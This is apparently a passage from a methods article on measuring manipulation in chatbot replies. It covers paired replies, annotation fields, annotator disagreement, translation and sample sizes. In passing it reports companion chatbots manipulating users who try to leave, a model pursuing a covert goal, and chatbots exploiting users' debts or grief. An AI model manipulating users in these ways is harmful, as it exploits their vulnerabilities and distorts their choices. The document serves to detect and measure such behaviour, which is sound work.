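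Each rewrite also needs new labels, because rewriting may have removed the manipulation. The detector's instructions can also affect its scores. Modzelewski and colleagues told their detectors to be "very conservative" and to answer "No" when unsure, which may explain part of the drop in scores on subtle text. Developers should use a development set to choose the wording of the instructions and the threshold before comparing results on matched replies.

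The same model should write both replies in a pair. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight ways of testing how persuasive models are. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, was among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. These scores reflect both how well a model can persuade and whether it tries. If models that avoid manipulation wrote only rational replies and other models wrote the manipulative ones, a detector could learn to recognise the models instead of the manipulation. Dropping any pair in which a model refused would prevent this, but the developer should report the refusals because they are probably most common for the harshest tactics.

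A detector should get credit for a pair only when it labels both replies correctly. A detector that flags everything would then score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 made errors at the same rates as on SafePersuasion, and its errors on the two replies were independent, it would get about 55% of pairs right (0.795 × 0.69).

### Four fields instead of one

A single label doesn't show why a text was judged manipulative or not. Separate fields for the reasons let people who define manipulation differently apply their own definitions to the same data.

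| Field | Question for the annotator | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Which rhetorical moves does the reply use? | The reply |
| Truth | Is each factual claim correct? | A fact sheet or outside sources |
| Omission | Does the reply leave out a fact that could change this user's choice? | A fact sheet |
| User's weaknesses | Does the reply press on something the user has revealed, such as grief or debt? | The earlier messages |

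A checker fills in the truth field by splitting the reply into separate claims, setting aside opinions and advice, and using the evidence to mark each remaining claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. A language model with web search can do much of this, but its ratings can correlate highly with fact-checkers' ratings and still be too lenient. The developer also needs to compare the average ratings, because a model that rated every claim 10 points too high would correlate perfectly. Each check needs a date, because prices and policies change.

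Omissions are harder to detect, because checking a reply for false claims doesn't reveal what it left out. The developer can write a fact sheet for each scenario before any model replies, and mark the facts that matter to the decision. For the fund message, these would include the annual fee and the seven bad years. The list of marked facts has to be short, or every concise answer will look evasive. It should also depend on the user, since an early withdrawal penalty matters more to someone who may need the money next month.

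The field for weaknesses should record whether the model exploits a weakness, not just whether it mentions one. A chatbot that brings up a user's debts to argue against an expensive purchase is giving a relevant reason, while one that says a new car would stop the neighbours from noticing those debts is exploiting them. One annotator should fill in the truth field and another the technique field, because someone who has just learned that a claim is false may start to see pressure in harmless wording.

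### Keeping the disagreements

Most projects reduce several annotators' answers to one label, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Szczęsny and colleagues also released all 5,100 individual records. Annotators answered "no influence" 474 times, but only 64 texts received that final label. Even if all five annotators had agreed on each of those texts, that would account for only 320 answers, so at least 154 went against the final label.

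Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition for programs that learn from such disagreements. In one task, the program predicts a soft label, meaning the share of annotators who choose each answer. Suppose three of five annotators call a reply manipulative. The soft label is 0.6 for "manipulative" and 0.4 for "not manipulative". The organisers score some of the datasets by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences. A detector that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 is off by

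$$|0.6-0.9| + |0.4-0.1| = 0.6$$

and one that predicts 0.55 and 0.45 is off by only 0.1. Under a majority label, the overconfident detector would look better.

For ratings on a scale, the organisers use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator rates a reply 2 out of 7, a prediction of 3 is off by 1 and a prediction of 7 is off by 5. The Manhattan distance would be the same for both predictions.

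In the other task, the program predicts each annotator's own answer. One team put as many of an annotator's past answers as possible into a language model's prompt, then combined its predictions for all the annotators into a soft label. Another team added details such as age and nationality. Nationality and ethnicity helped most, though the team noted the limits of relying on them. A chatbot operator could use such predictions to find replies that annotators in one country would accept and those in another would not. But the program might learn a stereotype of each country from a few people.

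Annotators can also disagree out of carelessness, and a soft label doesn't distinguish a misreading from a point of view. The project behind one of the competition's datasets addressed this well by having four annotators give a reason for each label, then judge whether each label and its reason were valid. In a manipulation dataset, someone might flag the rabies warning because they mistakenly believe that most patients recover. Someone else might flag it because the user had described severe health anxiety, which is a reasonable objection. Szczęsny and colleagues also had their annotators label the same 30 texts at the start and the end of the project. This check is worth copying because annotators who often contradict their own earlier labels provide weak evidence of real disagreement.

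Each reply needs at least five annotators. If 60% of a population would call a reply manipulative, a majority of a random panel of five will disagree 32% of the time. The developer could have 15 or 20 people read a few hundred of the most disputed replies.

### Countries and languages

Akbulut and colleagues found that chatbots affected people in India differently from people in the UK and the US. That result concerns beliefs and actions, so it doesn't prove that annotators in these countries would label replies differently, but it is a good reason to test whether they would. PUPPET's participants were all in the UK or the US, and 75% were white.

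Translation is the cheapest way to add languages. Yue and colleagues wrote their scenarios in Chinese and used a machine translation service to produce the English versions. Two bilingual experts then checked a random 10% by translating the English back into Chinese. This can catch changed facts but may miss a change in how much pressure the text puts on the user. For example, Polish has formal and informal ways of saying "you", and an English translation would not show that a chatbot had switched to the informal one halfway through a sales pitch, which may be a way of claiming friendship.

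Native speakers should therefore write scenarios in each language, and models should reply in that language. Bozdag and colleagues also call for multilingual work in their survey, which mainly covers English. This would take considerable work, because measuring recall separately for each language requires a full sample of manipulative replies in each one.

### How many replies to label

Suppose a developer expects a detector's recall to be near 0.8 and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If $R$ is the expected recall and $E$ the margin of error, the number of manipulative replies needed is

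$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times R(1-R)}{E^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

To find 246 manipulative replies in a random sample, annotators would have to read about 2,800 replies at a base rate of 8.8% (246/0.088), or 24,600 at 1%. If five annotators each spent a minute on every reply, their combined time would be about 233 hours for the smaller sample and 2,050 for the larger one.

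The 8.8% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because it comes from a model with a covert goal. Simulated users can't replace real ones, because Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated policy conversations than in real ones under both sets of instructions. If manipulative replies were as rare as severe reality distortion in *Who's in Charge?* (under one in 1,000), the sample would need more than 246,000 replies.

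The base rate of manipulation also depends heavily on the app and the point in the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that when researchers told companion chatbots they were leaving, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, compared with 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The study's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. A bank could not infer from these rates how often its own chatbot manipulates customers.

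The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If every conversation supplied five manipulative replies with a correlation of 0.3, the developer would need 2.2 times as many, or about 541. Taking one random reply from each conversation avoids the problem, as long as annotators can read the messages that came before that reply.

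User-rated conversations are easier to obtain, but they aren't a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A sample of highly rated conversations could therefore overstate the base rate, and a sample of complaints could miss manipulation that users enjoyed.

### Enriched samples

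A developer can save work by screening the traffic with a language model and labelling mainly the replies it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 replies are manipulative and that the screening produces these groups:

| | Flagged in screening | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Manipulative replies | 700 | 300 |
| Recall of the detector being tested | 90% | 40% |

Manipulation makes up 14% of the flagged group, so annotators would need to read about 1,760 replies to find 246 cases, instead of 24,600. But the developer would then report a recall of 90%, when the true figure is 75% (630 + 120 out of 1,000). The detector's precision would also look much better than it would be in use, because manipulation is more common in the flagged group.

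The usual correction is to label some unflagged replies as well and weight each label by the number of replies it represents. If annotators read 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged replies, each one represents 47.5. They would find only about six manipulative replies, representing about 300 in the full set. The margin of error on recall would be about 12 points instead of 5.

A looser screen works better. If it flagged 20,000 replies, including 950 of the manipulative ones, annotators would read about 5,200 of the flagged replies to find 246 manipulative ones. The 50 manipulative replies it missed could then change the recall by at most 5 points. The developer would still need to sample the unflagged replies to confirm that the screen missed so few.

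Weighting works only if every reply had some chance of selection. The comments that Kong and colleagues discarded before annotation had no chance, so weighting can't correct for them. A developer also shouldn't screen with the detector being tested or a closely related one, because the sample would then contain few of the replies that the detector misses.
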